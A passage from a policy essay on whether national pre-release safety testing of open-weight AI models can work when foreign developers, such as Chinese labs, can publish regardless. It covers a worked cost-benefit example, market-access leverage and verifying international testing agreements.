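Pre-release rules bind only developers a government can reach. NTIA warned in 2024 that if other countries with capable developers did not restrict open weights, the risks would persist whatever the United States did. Moonshot published K3 from China, so an American testing law could not have stopped it.

How far this weakens a national rule depends on how soon a foreign developer would publish an equally dangerous model. Suppose the benefit of 100 and the loss of 10,000 would both build up evenly over five years, and a foreign rival will publish such a model in three months regardless. Stopping the domestic model then prevents only three months of harm. The value of the test falls from 99 to 4.95, just below its cost of 5. If the rival is a year behind, the test is worth 19.8, still more than its cost.

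Each government can make the same argument about the other, and both can end up testing nothing. If both required the same test and it gave the same verdict on both models, the test would again be worth 99, for a combined cost of 10. The objection therefore supports seeking common rules more than having none.

A government also has some influence over foreign developers through its market. The AI Act applies to anyone who supplies a model in the EU, wherever they are based. MacCarthy would require all models, open and closed, to pass an American safety review before entering the US market. He would also ban models that fail, and compares this to gun control, which governments enforce even though some criminals still get guns.

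A ban would not stop a skilled group that already has a copy, so market access works better as an incentive before release. A Chinese company that wants paying customers in America or Europe may accept a test to keep them, and some Chinese companies already take some precautions. Z.AI has backed worst-case testing and released GLM-5.3 in stages without any American law requiring it. China's rules for generative AI cover open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues find that these rules deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights.

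Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, including in China, to be effective. He thinks limited cooperation is possible because preventing biological attacks is in China's interest too. Brookings and Tsinghua University have held an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and its members have explored whether the two countries could coordinate against misuse by non-state groups. Willison reports that in July 2026, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow the automation of AI research.

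An agreement on tests would be harder to verify than one on uranium, because a developer could test one version of a model and publish another. But if the developer published the weights, inspectors could download them and compare them with the version that was tested. By the time they discovered the deception, they could not recall the model, but they could still refuse the developer's next one.

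The United States and China were due to begin official talks on AI safety in September 2026. MacCarthy argued beforehand that by exempting open models from its own review, Washington had given away something it could have offered in return for Chinese cooperation.
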